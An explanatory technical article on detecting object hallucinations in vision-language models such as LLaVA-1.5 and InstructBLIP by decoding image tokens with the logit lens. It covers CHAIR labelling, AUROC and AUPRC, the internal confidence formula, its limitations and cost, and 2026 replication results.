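# Internal confidence: detecting object hallucinations by decoding a vision-language model's image tokens

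## Object hallucination and reading a vision-language model layer by layer

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes an image, encoded as a sequence of vectors that it processes like words. People use such models to caption photographs and answer questions about them. Sometimes the model's text mentions an object that is not in the picture, which researchers call an object hallucination. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018) gives the example of a system that captioned a photograph of a woman on the phone "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", although there was no bench. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues note in the paper that many visually impaired users of automatic captions would rather have a correct caption than a complete one.

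A detector has to decide whether each object named in a caption like this is in the picture. It usually does so in two steps, which *Instruction Lens Score* (Lai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) states explicitly. The detector computes a score $S(o)$ for the object $o$, then calls the object real if the score is above a threshold $\mu$ and hallucinated otherwise. The difficulty is in finding a score that separates real objects from hallucinated ones.

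Internal confidence is one such score. In *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations*, Nick Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues (2024) compute it from the vectors that represent the image inside the model. They decode each vector into words at every layer and take the highest probability that the object's word reaches across all vectors and layers. For a photograph of a man and a girl on horseback, the model LLaVA-1.5 wrote a caption that put a dining table in the background. "Horse" scored 96.33% and "dining table" 2.43%, so the table is probably a hallucination.

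Rohrbach and colleagues discuss the caption "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork", in which the fork is hallucinated. A classifier given only the image predicted bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table, while a language model given only the preceding words ranked "fork" first. If the fork came from language patterns, the image's vectors may hold little trace of it, which is a reason to look for evidence of hallucination in those vectors.

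### From picture to caption

*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA-1.5-7B, which consists of a vision encoder, a mapping network and a language model. The vision encoder comes from CLIP, a system trained to bring an image's vector closer to its caption's vector. The encoder takes an image of 336 by 336 pixels and divides it into a 24 by 24 grid of 576 patches, each 14 by 14 pixels. It outputs one feature vector per patch. The encoder mixes information between all the patches, so the vector for a patch of mane can already contain information about the rider or the field.

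The mapping network then converts each feature vector into a vector of the same length as the language model's word vectors. The first LLaVA, described in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), did this by multiplying each feature vector by a single matrix. Liu and colleagues replaced the matrix with a small two-layer network and got better results. Both versions produce one output vector, called an image token, for each feature vector, so the 576 image tokens keep the order of the grid.

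The language model is Vicuna-7B, a stack of 32 decoder layers according to the specification in *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026). The image tokens enter ahead of the tokens of the user's prompt (a text token is a word or a piece of one). At every position in the sequence, each layer adds two terms to the vector it receives:

$$h_l(x) = h_{l-1}(x) + a_l(x) + f_l(x)$$

Here $h_l(x)$ is the hidden vector of token $x$ after layer $l$. Attention produces $a_l(x)$, bringing in information from other positions, and a feed-forward network that works on one position at a time produces $f_l(x)$. After layer 32, the model converts the hidden vector at the last position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It picks a token, appends it to the sequence and repeats the process until the caption is complete.

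In the language model, a token can draw on the tokens before it but not on those after it, so the words of a caption can draw on the image tokens. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) points out that whatever one decodes from the image tokens depends on the image and not on the question, because the question comes after the image.

In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) tested whether image tokens still represent their own patches when the language model uses them, or whether their content has spread over the whole grid. They overwrote selected tokens with an average vector and asked LLaVA-1.5 to describe the image again. When they overwrote the tokens at an object's location and their immediate neighbours, about 33 tokens on average, the object disappeared from 71.79% of the descriptions that had named it. Overwriting 40 random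 tokens removed it from only 2.44%. Overwriting the object's own tokens without the neighbours removed it from 33.33%, so the information is local but extends somewhat into the neighbouring tokens. The test used simple pictures with one small instance of the object, and the results may be less clear for crowded scenes.

InstructBLIP, the other model that Nick Jiang and colleagues study in detail, has no such grid. Its mapping network, a Query Transformer or Q-Former, uses a fixed set of learned query vectors to gather information from the encoder's whole output. *InstructBLIP* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives the number of queries only as $K$, but the model starts from the pretrained BLIP-2, which uses 32 (*BLIP-2*, 2023). So the language model receives 32 image tokens, while LLaVA's receives 576. *Slot-VLM* (2024) plots the attention of the BLIP-2 queries. A single query attends to different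 regions in each of the 12 attention heads, and there is no obvious sign that different queries cover different parts of the scene's contents. An InstructBLIP token can therefore be tested for whether it decodes to "horse", but it can hardly be used to locate the horse in the picture.

In InstructBLIP, the user's instruction also enters the Q-Former, where it interacts with the queries, so the image tokens depend on what the user asked.

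### The logit lens

To predict the next token, the model multiplies an unembedding matrix, $W_U$, by the last hidden vector. The matrix has one row per vocabulary token, so this gives one number per token, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. With a vocabulary of just "horse", "dog" and "table" and logits of 5, 3 and 1, the probabilities are 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. The probabilities always add up to 100%, so when a vector decodes strongly to one word, little is left for the rest.

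Hidden vectors have the same length at every layer, so one can apply $W_U$ to any of them, not just the last. This technique is called the logit lens, and the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced it in a 2020 post about the text model GPT-2. In GPT-2, the early layers often decode to nonsense, a fair guess at the next word appears somewhere in the middle, and later layers refine it. The additive form of the layers helps explain this pattern, because each layer adds to the vector it receives and there is no particular reason for the encoding to change along the way.

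For an image token $k_i$ at layer $l$, the probability of vocabulary token $v$ is

$$p_l(v \mid k_i) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\, h_l(k_i)\big)_v = \frac{\exp(\mathrm{logit}_v)}{\sum_{u \in V} \exp(\mathrm{logit}_u)}$$

where $V$ is the vocabulary. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the same expression to find which words, "cat" or "bottle" for instance, a model associates most strongly with each patch.

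It is surprising that decoding image tokens this way gives anything sensible. A text model learns to predict the next token at every position, which tends to push its hidden vectors towards the rows of $W_U$. Image tokens have no next word to predict. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) shows that the usual training loss covers only the caption tokens. Neo and colleagues also call the result surprising, and add that the vectors leaving LLaVA's mapping network are meaningless when decoded directly.

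The lens works even when the language model has not been fine-tuned on images. LLaVA's training adjusts the language model on conversations about images, but InstructBLIP's training leaves it unchanged, and the lens works in both. It also works in several models that Krojer and colleagues built by training only the mapping network. Another of their findings may be part of the explanation. Image tokens at the input or in the first layers resemble the hidden vectors that text has in the middle layers (around layers 8 to 16) more than they resemble raw word vectors. The mapping network seems to produce vectors that are like partly processed words, which the remaining layers would then move towards the output vocabulary as they do with text. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has yet shown that it is correct.

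In LLaVA, *Encoded but Unused* finds that the image tokens inside a plate decode to nothing informative in the early layers, then to "plate", "white" and "round" from the middle layers on. Neo and colleagues tested this more systematically on 170 photographs with fairly large objects. At the best layer for each image, an average of 23.7% of the object's patches had the correct class word as their top token. That layer was on average number 26 of 33, counting the input. For the smaller Qwen2-VL-2B, the share was 6.5%. Exact matching is a strict test because tokens often decode to something more specific than the class. For example, patches of a patterned sweater gave "diam", presumably the start of "diamond".

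Krojer and colleagues used a looser criterion. They showed GPT-5 the patch and the top five words and asked whether any of the words fitted the image. Averaged over 15 models and all the layers they examined, the logit lens made 24% of image tokens readable, mostly in later layers. Their own method, which compares image tokens with the hidden vectors of words in real sentences, made 68% readable. The logit lens therefore misses much of what image tokens contain, and a token that decodes to gibberish may still encode an object. Internal confidence is less affected than these percentages suggest, because it takes a maximum and so needs only one readable token. But an object with no readable token will look like a hallucination.

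### CHAIR labels and the benchmarks

Testing a hallucination detector requires knowing which objects are in each image. Most work on internal confidence uses images from COCO, where people have outlined objects from 80 categories and written several captions per image. Objects365 is another annotated dataset, with 365 categories. Instead of captions, POPE uses yes/no questions about COCO images ("Is there a dog in this image?"), with the objects chosen at random, by how common they are, or adversarially.

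The standard procedure for labelling hallucinated objects in captions is CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), from a 2018 paper by Rohrbach and colleagues. It splits a caption into words, converts each to the singular and looks it up in a list of synonyms for the 80 COCO categories, so that "player" counts as a person. It handles compounds separately, so that a hot dog does not count as a dog. CHAIR then labels an object in the model's caption as hallucinated if it is neither among the objects outlined in the image nor mentioned in the human captions.

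Both sources are necessary. COCO outlines dining tables but not coffee tables, which people also call tables, so using the outlines alone would count many correct mentions as errors. Captions alone are also insufficient, because people rarely list everything in view. Even with both, the matching ignores context, so the colour "orange" can be counted as the fruit.

Two rates come out of the labels:

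$$\mathrm{CHAIR}_I = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}, \qquad \mathrm{CHAIR}_S = \frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

The caption with the bench mentions three objects (the woman, the phone and the bench), and the bench is not in the image, so $\mathrm{CHAIR}_I$ is 0.33. $\mathrm{CHAIR}_S$ is 1.00 because the only caption being scored contains a hallucinated object. Another system wrote only that a woman is talking on a cell phone, which scores zero on both. CIDEr and SPICE, two conventional measures of caption quality, nonetheless scored the caption with the bench higher.

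The captioning systems of 2018 mentioned an object that wasn't in the image in 7.4% to 17.7% of their captions on the main test set. Nick Jiang and colleagues measured 51.1% for LLaVA-1.5 and 54.1% for InstructBLIP. The newer captions run to a paragraph and have many more chances to include an absent object, so these figures overstate how much worse the models became. Of all the objects mentioned, 14.6% were absent for LLaVA-1.5 and 15.0% for InstructBLIP, compared with 5.4% to 12.9% for the older systems.

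The hallucinated share also depends on how one counts objects. LLaVA's captions in that experiment contained 4,372 hallucinated and 15,053 real objects when each object counts once per caption. The hallucinated share is then 22.5%, well above 14.6%, probably because captions repeat real objects more often than invented ones. This share affects how one should interpret a detector's accuracy.

### AUROC and AUPRC

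A detector's error rate depends on where one sets the threshold, so papers usually grade the ranking that the scores produce. Take an invented set of eight objects, six real and two hallucinated, in order of score:

| Object | Score | CHAIR label |
|---|---|---|
| horse | 0.96 | real |
| dog | 0.90 | real |
| truck | 0.75 | real |
| bench | 0.60 | hallucinated |
| car | 0.45 | real |
| chair | 0.30 | real |
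| dining table | 0.10 | hallucinated |
| person | 0.02 | real |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. There are 12 ways to pair a real object with a hallucinated one. Three real objects score above the hallucinated bench and five above the hallucinated dining table, so 8 of the 12 pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 66.7%. Guessing gives 50%. The AUROC is the same if hallucinations are the positive class and objects are ranked from the lowest score up, because the same 8 pairs are in the right order.

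AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve (some papers write AUPR or mAP), does not have this symmetry. Precision is the share of positives among the objects picked so far, and AUPRC is the average of the precisions at each positive, going down the ranking. With real objects as positives, the ranking starts at the horse and the precisions are 1, 1, 1, 4/5, 5/6 and 6/8, for an AUPRC of 89.7%. With hallucinated objects as positives, the ranking is read from the bottom. The dining table comes second, at a precision of 1/2, and the bench fifth, at 2/5, for an AUPRC of 45%.

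The chance level for AUPRC is the share of positives, so it is 75% in one case and 25% in the other, even though the scores and labels are the same. The lower AUPRC also reflects a fact that the AUROC hides, which is that catching both hallucinations means flagging five objects, three of them real. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports AUPRC because hallucinations are the minority class. It treats "hallucinated" as positive, which puts chance at 25.1% for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Nick Jiang and colleagues treat "real" as positive, which would put chance at 74.9% on the same objects. An AUPRC of 60% would therefore be a good result under the first convention but worse than guessing under the second.

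## Computing the internal confidence score

A detector can compute internal confidence from the model's own run on the image, without extra training or a second model. For LLaVA-1.5-7B the procedure is as follows:

1. Give the model the image and a prompt such as "Please describe this image in detail", and let it write a caption.
2. List the objects that the caption names. In the COCO tests CHAIR's synonym list does this job, so the tests skip anything outside the 80 categories.
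3. Keep the hidden vector of each of the 576 image tokens after each of the 32 layers, which makes 576 × 32 = 18,432 vectors.
4. Multiply each vector by the unembedding matrix and apply the softmax, to get a probability for every token in the vocabulary.
5. For each object, look up the probability of its word in all 18,432 distributions and keep the highest.
6. Call the object hallucinated if this highest value is below a threshold, and real otherwise.

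Nick Jiang and colleagues write the fifth step as

$$c_o = \max_{\substack{1 \le l \le L \\ 1 \le i \le n}} \big\{ \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\, h_l(k_i)\big)_o \big\}$$

As before, $h_l(k_i)$ is the hidden vector of image token $k_i$ after layer $l$, with $n$ image tokens and $L$ layers in total. The subscript $o$ selects the probability of the object's word. Layers are counted from 1, so the score excludes the vectors that come straight from the mapping network. InstructBLIP-7B also uses Vicuna-7B as its language model but has only 32 image tokens, so its maximum is taken over 32 tokens × 32 layers = 1,024 values.

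The caption only supplies the words to look up and does not appear in the formula, so one can also score objects that the caption never mentions. Nick Jiang and colleagues scored all 80 COCO categories on 5,000 images, and the objects present in an image generally scored higher than the absent ones. Chen and colleagues use $1 - c_o$, so that a high value means a likely hallucination, which reverses the ranking but does not otherwise change it.

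### A small example

Suppose an image has only four tokens, which cover some sky, a horse's head, the horse's body and some grass, and the language model has three layers. The caption mentions a horse and a bench. Decoding the twelve hidden vectors gives these (invented) probabilities:

| Image token | "horse", layer 1 | layer 2 | layer 3 | "bench", layer 1 | layer 2 | layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
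| sky | 0% | 1% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| head | 0% | 35% | 62% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| body | 1% | 81% | 44% | 0% | 2% | 1% |
| grass | 0% | 4% | 3% | 1% | 6% | 3% |

The highest value for "horse" is 81%, at the body token after layer 2, so the horse's internal confidence is 81%. For "bench" it is 6%, at the grass token after layer 2. With a threshold of 10%, the detector accepts the horse and flags the bench.

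The two horse tokens peak at different layers. Reading only layer 3 would have given the horse 62%, and reading only layer 1 would have missed it. Taking the maximum avoids having to know in advance which layer is best for each object.

Taking the maximum over layers separately for each of the four tokens gives a rough map of where the horse is. "Horse" then has a probability of 1% in the sky, 62% at the head, 81% at the body and 4% in the grass. For LLaVA, the same calculation gives a 24 by 24 map, and the object's internal confidence is the highest value on it.

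### Scores for real captions

Nick Jiang and colleagues print the scores for twelve captions. Six of them are:

| Model | Scene described in the caption | Internal confidence |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | City street | traffic light 97.61%, truck 90.28%, car 47.20%, person 0.44% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Church with a clock tower | clock 98.04%, car 7.20%, person 2.10% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Anniversary party | cake 99.99%, table 88.02%, chair 57.04%, cup 6.85%, TV 0.69%, man 96.33% |
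| InstructBLIP | Cat on a red chair | cat 95.21%, chair 88.33%, table 4.16%, cup 0.13% |
| InstructBLIP | Kitchen sink | sink 97.07%, spoon 5.19%, knife 0.30%, fork 0.07% |
| InstructBLIP | Parked airliner | airplane 56.59%, plane 19.46%, person 0.53%, fire hydrant 0.23% |

In the street scene, LLaVA described cars and trucks parked along the road, several traffic lights, and pedestrians on the sidewalk. With a threshold of 10%, the detector would accept the traffic light, the truck and the car, and flag the person. There may still have been people in the street, because image tokens that show people may decode to more specific words than "person".

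The four scores for the street add up to 235.5%. Each softmax distribution adds up to 100%, so the traffic light, the truck and the car must have reached their peaks in three different distributions. The 47.20% for "car" is the highest probability that the word reached at positions where the model had no word to predict, not the chance that there is a car. Such a score is useful only when compared with other scores or with a threshold tested on labelled images.

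### Taking the maximum

Using the maximum instead of an average keeps small objects from getting low scores just because they cover few tokens. Suppose a cup covers three of LLaVA's 576 tokens, and each of them decodes to "cup" with a probability of 90% in ten of the layers. Then 30 of the 18,432 values are 90%. If the rest are close to zero, the average is about 0.15%, while the maximum is 90%. A horse that fills half the picture would have a far higher average than the cup, although both are in the picture.

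Because internal confidence is a maximum, a single stray token can decide the result. If the sky token in the small example had decoded to "bench" with a probability of 70% after layer 2, the bench's internal confidence would have risen from 6% to 70%, and the detector would have accepted it. The average for "bench" would have risen only from 1.2% to 7%, still well below the horse's average of 19%.

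This risk grows with the number of values. Suppose each value had a one in 10,000 chance of passing the threshold by accident, independently of the others. An absent object would then have an 84% chance of passing in LLaVA ($1 - 0.9999^{18432}$) and a 10% chance in InstructBLIP, which has 1,024 values. The real values are far from independent, because a wrong reading tends to repeat across neighbouring tokens and successive layers, so the true risk is lower than this calculation suggests. However, a model with more image tokens still has more opportunities for a false high score.

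This is one reason not to reuse one model's threshold for another. Nick Jiang and colleagues chose thresholds between 10% and 40% for the four models in which they removed objects.

Some false high scores are also caused by the image itself. Lai and colleagues show a skiing scene in which image tokens give a misleadingly high probability to "bag", a hallucinated object. They argue that such errors can arise in the vision encoder or in the language model. If several tokens give the wrong word a high probability, averaging a few of the highest values would not help much either.

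Nick Jiang and colleagues do not compare the maximum with an average. The closest test comes from Lai and colleagues, who compute a different score by decoding the tokens of the user's instruction. Their detector became slightly worse as they averaged over more of the highest-scoring tokens instead of using only the highest. But an instruction has few tokens, so the result may not hold for 576 image tokens at 32 layers.

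### From words to vocabulary tokens

The formula treats each object's name as a single vocabulary entry. Many names take up two or more entries, either because they have two words ("traffic light") or because the tokenizer splits a rare word into pieces.

When a model writes text, the probability of a two-token name such as "traffic light" is the probability of "traffic" times the probability of "light" given "traffic". This can't be calculated for an image token, because the logit lens gives only one distribution per hidden vector and none conditioned on "traffic". The score therefore needs another rule for combining the tokens' separate probabilities, and the choice of rule can change whether an object is classified as hallucinated.

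When an object's name has several tokens, Nick Jiang and colleagues use the highest probability among them as the score. If a picture shows a dog, and the highest probability is 95% for "dog" and 1% for "hot", a hallucinated "hot dog" scores 95%. They acknowledge the problem in general terms, writing that tokens common to several words can add noise. For their maps of where an object is, they average the tokens' probabilities instead, which would give about 48% here.

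Chen et al. and Lai et al. use only the first token of an object's name, following earlier work on other detectors. The hot dog then scores 1%, which is correct for this picture. But COCO has separate categories for baseball bats and baseball gloves, which always get the same score because both names start with "baseball", even in a photograph of a player with a glove and no bat. This method would also score a fire hydrant by the word "fire".

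The maximum over all of a word's tokens is never lower than the first token's value, so the later replications, which use only the first token, give some objects lower scores than the original method would. Their accuracy figures are therefore for a slightly different detector. The two rules give the same score for single-token names.

Singulars, plurals and synonyms cause a related problem, because "cup", "cups" and "mug" have separate entries and compete for probability within each distribution. If an image token's distribution assigns 60% to "cups", it can assign at most 40% to "cup", however clearly the token represents a cup.

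In the examples that Nick Jiang and colleagues print, the scored word often differs from the word in the caption. LLaVA's caption for the anniversary party mentions "several cups", but the 6.85% score is for "cup". The caption for the church mentions two "people", but the 2.10% score is for "person". This fits the way CHAIR matches words. Chen and colleagues instead look up the first token of the word as the model wrote it, so they could get a different score for the same mention.

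InstructBLIP's caption first calls the airliner an "airplane" and then a "plane", and the scores are 56.59% and 19.46%. Nick Jiang and colleagues use a threshold of 20% for InstructBLIP when they remove objects. With that threshold, the detector would accept "airplane" and flag "plane", although both words refer to the same object.

One could score every synonym of a category and keep the highest value. This would let the plane pass, but it would also give every hallucinated object more chances to pass, just as more image tokens do. The effect would be largest for categories with many synonyms, such as "person".

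### Position in the caption

Internal confidence gives a word the same score wherever it appears in the caption. LLaVA's image tokens come first in the sequence, so all 18,432 of their hidden vectors are fixed before the model writes its first word.

Chen and colleagues compared internal confidence with other detectors by deleting the sentences that precede an object's mention in the caption and recomputing the scores. Internal confidence stayed the same, but the scores changed for four methods that use the hidden vectors or attention of the caption's words. Staying the same is an advantage if a word's position in the caption misleads a detector.

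Internal confidence cannot score individual mentions of an object, because it gives each word a single score for the whole image. If a caption correctly describes a dog on a sofa and then adds a nonexistent second dog by the door, both mentions get the same score. CHAIR would not count the second dog as an error either, because it only checks whether the category is present, so this limitation does not lower internal confidence's results on the standard benchmarks.

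Locating the object's word in the caption also requires less precision than it does for other detectors. Chen and colleagues had to prevent a search for "table" from stopping at "tablecloth", and to keep their software from finding a "man" in "a calm man" after the tokenizer had dropped the spaces. Such a mistake gives the wrong vector to a detector that uses the hidden vector at the word's position. Internal confidence needs only the correct vocabulary entry, though a false match can still add to the list an object that is not in the caption.

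In InstructBLIP the score is equally independent of the caption, but it can change with the prompt, as the image tokens do.

### Final normalisation

The published formula leaves out a step that affects the scores. Vicuna does not multiply the last hidden vector by $W_U$ directly. It first rescales the vector:

$$\hat{h} = g \odot \frac{h}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} h_j^2}}$$

The denominator is the typical size of the $d$ entries in $h$, so dividing by it gives every vector about the same length. The model then multiplies each entry by its own learned weight, written $g \odot$. Nick Jiang and colleagues write the logit lens as $W_U \cdot h_l$ and do not say whether they normalise the vectors from earlier layers first.

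This matters because the size of the logits affects the softmax probabilities. In the earlier example with logits of 5, 3 and 1, "horse" had a probability of 86.7%. If the hidden vector were half as long, the logits would be 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5, and the probability of "horse" would drop to 66.5%. If it were twice as long, the probability would rise to 98.2%. The three words stay in the same order in each case, but internal confidence compares probabilities between layers and tokens, so the values of the probabilities matter as well as their order.

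Hidden vectors in models like Vicuna usually grow from layer to layer. Without the normalisation, late layers would tend to give sharper distributions, so the maximum would come from late layers more often. The normalisation's learned weights can also change which word ranks first. Two implementations that differ in this step may therefore need different thresholds and could even rank the same objects differently.

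Some evidence suggests that the scale of the logits affects detection. Lai and colleagues, in their score for instruction tokens, divide all logits by 10 before the softmax to reduce overconfident values. Detection improved as they increased the divisor, then levelled off.

### Computing cost

Vicuna-7B's hidden vectors have 4,096 entries and its vocabulary has about 32,000 tokens. Decoding one vector therefore takes about 131 million multiply-adds (4,096 × 32,000), and decoding all 18,432 vectors in LLaVA takes about 2.4 trillion.

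The 32 layers contain about 6.5 billion weights, so running the 576 image tokens through them takes roughly 3.7 trillion multiply-adds. Decoding every layer adds about two thirds to that computation. For InstructBLIP, decoding every layer takes only 134 billion multiply-adds, because it has one-eighteenth as many image tokens.

This computation is done once per image, and the amount hardly depends on the number of objects. The softmax divides by a sum over the whole vocabulary, so finding the probability of "horse" requires all 32,000 logits, even though the logit for "horse" itself needs only one row of $W_U$. Looking up a second object then requires almost no extra computation.

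Memory could be a bigger obstacle than arithmetic. Storing every probability would take about 1.2 gigabytes per image (590 million numbers at two bytes each). But one can decode one layer at a time and keep only the highest probability so far for each vocabulary token. The result is a list of 32,000 numbers for the image, which one can use to look up the score of any word.

Using LLaVA, Lai and colleagues measured 1,870 milliseconds for generating an answer and 38.5 milliseconds for decoding the image tokens at layer 32, the only layer whose image tokens their method uses. They did not time internal confidence. If decoding took as long at each of the 32 layers, internal confidence would take about 1.2 seconds to compute, or two thirds of the time it takes to generate the answer.

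The real figure is probably lower. One layer needs about 75 billion multiply-adds, which a data-centre GPU can finish in a few milliseconds, so much of the 38.5 milliseconds is probably overhead that a better implementation could avoid. Writing an answer is slow because the model has to produce tokens one at a time, whereas it can decode all the image tokens of a layer at once.

In the same measurements on Qwen3-VL-8B, a newer model, decoding one layer took 97.6 milliseconds and generating the answer took 19,550. At that speed, decoding all 36 layers would take 3.5 seconds, or 18% of the time taken to generate the answer. Skipping the early layers, where image tokens rarely decode to anything sensible, would save time in either model but could miss an object whose word has its highest probability in one of those layers.

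## How accurately the score separates real from hallucinated objects

Nick Jiang and colleagues first tested internal confidence as a detector on 5,000 images from COCO's training set. LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP-7B captioned the images, and the researchers checked how well the scores of the objects in the captions matched the ground truth.

The baseline was the output probability, which is the probability the model gives the object's word when writing it. For a word with several tokens, this was the highest of the tokens' probabilities. Earlier work had found that models hallucinate more often when they are unsure of the next word, so a low output probability should be a sign of hallucination.

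On InstructBLIP, using internal confidence instead of the output probability raised the AUROC from 0.55 to 0.83 and the mAP from 0.53 to 0.78. On LLaVA, it raised the AUROC from 0.47 to 0.68 and the mAP from 0.49 to 0.60. An AUROC of 0.68 means that a randomly chosen real object in LLaVA's captions scored higher than a randomly chosen hallucinated one 68% of the time. The output probability's AUROC of 0.47 is slightly worse than guessing.

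The paper's reported improvements of 47.17% and 22.45% are relative gains in mAP, which rose from 0.53 to 0.78 and from 0.49 to 0.60, or by 25 and 11 percentage points. Relative gains are even less informative for AUROC, because random guessing already scores 0.5. If we rescale AUROC so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect ranking scores 1, LLaVA's 0.68 becomes 0.36 and InstructBLIP's 0.83 becomes 0.66.

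A smaller test covered two stronger models on 500 images. Internal confidence had an AUROC of 0.75 on LLaVA-NeXT 7B and 0.83 on Cambrian-1 8B, compared with 0.66 and 0.73 for the output probability. These figures are less certain because Cambrian-1 rarely hallucinates. With beam search, it named an absent object in only 46 of its 500 captions (9.2%). If there were about 50 hallucinated objects, the choice of images could move the AUROC by roughly 0.04 either way.

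### Measurements from 2026

Two groups tested internal confidence again in 2026, each comparing it with other detectors. Chen and colleagues used 5,000 COCO validation images and eight models. Lai and colleagues averaged results over three random samples of 5,000 images and used five models, plus larger versions of two of them. Both groups also used Objects365, and Lai and colleagues added two question sets, POPE and CLEVR. CLEVR asks about computer-generated scenes of simple shapes. The table gives the AUROC in percent, and a dash marks a combination that nobody tested.

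| Model | COCO, Nick Jiang and colleagues | COCO, Chen and colleagues | COCO, Lai and colleagues | Objects365, Chen and colleagues | Objects365, Lai and colleagues | POPE, Lai and colleagues | CLEVR, Lai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 68 | 78.6 | 73.45 | 67.0 | 70.45 | 54.41 | 41.72 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | – | 74.8 | 73.66 | 64.2 | – | – | – |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 83 | 88.1 | 81.62 | 72.9 | 71.46 | 52.00 | 47.18 |
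| InstructBLIP-13B | – | – | 72.34 | – | – | – | – |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 75 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Cambrian-1 8B | 83 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | – | 69.1 | 67.68 | 68.8 | 64.50 | 46.39 | 56.11 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | – | 74.2 | – | – | – | – | – |
| InternVL2-8B | – | 77.1 | – | 69.3 | – | – | – |
| InternVL3.5-8B | – | 62.8 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Gemma-4-E4B | – | 69.8 | – | 59.0 | – | – | – |
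| mPLUG-Owl3-8B | – | – | 65.07 | – | 64.57 | 55.46 | 53.76 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | – | – | 71.89 | – | 64.10 | 63.74 | 51.79 |

Internal confidence does better than chance on every captioning test, but the margin varies widely. The average is 76.2% on COCO and 66.9% on Objects365 across the six models that Chen and colleagues tested on both datasets.

To see what these figures would mean for a user, one can assume that the scores of real and hallucinated objects follow two bell curves of equal width (possibly after rescaling the scores, which leaves the ranking unchanged). The share $F$ of real objects that the detector wrongly flags then depends only on the AUROC $A$ and the share $H$ of hallucinated objects that it catches:

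$$F = \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(H) - \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(A)\big)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With the AUROC values of Chen and colleagues, a detector set to catch 80% of hallucinated objects would wrongly flag about 20% of the real objects for InstructBLIP, 39% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 55% for Qwen3-VL-8B. About 25 out of 100 objects in LLaVA's captions are hallucinated. The detector would catch 20 of these and also flag 29 real ones, so most of its warnings would be false. Out of 100 objects in Qwen3-VL's captions, it would catch 17 hallucinated ones and wrongly flag 44 real ones.

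The advantage over the output probability is also much smaller than in the original test. Chen and colleagues measured the output probability of the first token only, and it reached an AUROC of 72.4% on LLaVA-1.5-7B and 81.1% on InstructBLIP. Internal confidence was ahead by 6 and 7 points, compared with 21 and 28 in the original test. The original test used the highest probability among a name's tokens, which may have weakened its baseline. Once a model has written "traffic", it is almost certain to write "light", whether or not the picture contains a traffic light, so names of several tokens nearly always get a high value.

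In some tests, the output probability scored higher than internal confidence. The gap was 4 points on InternVL3.5-8B, and on Objects365 it was 3 points for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 5 for LLaVA-1.5-13B. In the COCO test of Lai and colleagues, it was 1 point on mPLUG-Owl3-8B. An even simpler method, the token position baseline, reached 83.4% on LLaVA-1.5-7B. It ignores the image and rates an object as more likely to be hallucinated the later it appears in the caption.

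Larger models do not give better results. LLaVA-1.5-13B is 4 points below the 7B version in one test and level with it in the other, and InstructBLIP-13B is 9 points below InstructBLIP-7B. Newer models show no clear trend. The AUROC rises by 5 points from Qwen3-VL-8B to Qwen3.5-9B but falls by 14 from InternVL2-8B to InternVL3.5-8B.

Hallucinations may be harder to detect in models that hallucinate less. Lai and colleagues tested LLaVA-RLAIF-V-7B, a version of LLaVA trained further on feedback from AI models. Only 6.72% of the objects in its captions were hallucinated, compared with 22.34% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, but the AUROC of internal confidence was also lower, at 67.76% instead of 73.45%. Lai and colleagues suggest that the extra training had already removed many of the hallucinations that are easy to detect. For LLaVA-RLHF-7B, a version trained on human preferences, the AUROC was 71.23%.

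### Why the AUROC values differ

The three values for LLaVA-1.5-7B on COCO are 68%, 78.6% and 73.45%. Sampling error is unlikely to explain such gaps. Lai and colleagues' average of 73.45% comes from three samples with a standard deviation of 1.35 points, so 78.6% is almost four standard deviations above it.

The tests used different images. Nick Jiang and colleagues took theirs from COCO's training set, and both LLaVA and InstructBLIP were trained on images from that set. A model's captions of images it was trained on may contain different hallucinations from its captions of new ones, although nobody has tested whether this affects internal confidence.

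The 2026 tests also scored object names that span several tokens by their first token instead of their highest-scoring one. This could explain some of the gap between the original result and the later ones, but not the differences among the later results, since those tests used the same rule.

Chen and colleagues also matched words differently. They scored only the first mention of each object, left out the word "orange", and added checks against false matches. Internal confidence gives every mention of an object in a caption the same score, but counting repeats would still give an object named five times five times the weight. This could raise the AUROC if the repeated objects are large and easy to decode, or lower it if they are people whose image tokens decode to something more specific than "person".

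The wording of the prompt seems to matter little. Chen and colleagues repeated their test with a prompt that asked for the most obvious objects first and smaller background details afterwards. Internal confidence's average across the six models fell only from 76.2% to 75.5%, and the largest change for any model was a 3.1-point drop, on Qwen3-VL-8B.

None of this fully explains why the two 2026 tests disagree. Their results are within 1.5 points on LLaVA-1.5-13B and Qwen3-VL-8B, but 5 points apart on LLaVA-1.5-7B and 6 points apart on InstructBLIP-7B. A general difference in procedure would probably affect all four models. The cause could be an implementation detail, such as whether the code normalises the hidden vectors before decoding them, but neither group reports enough to tell.

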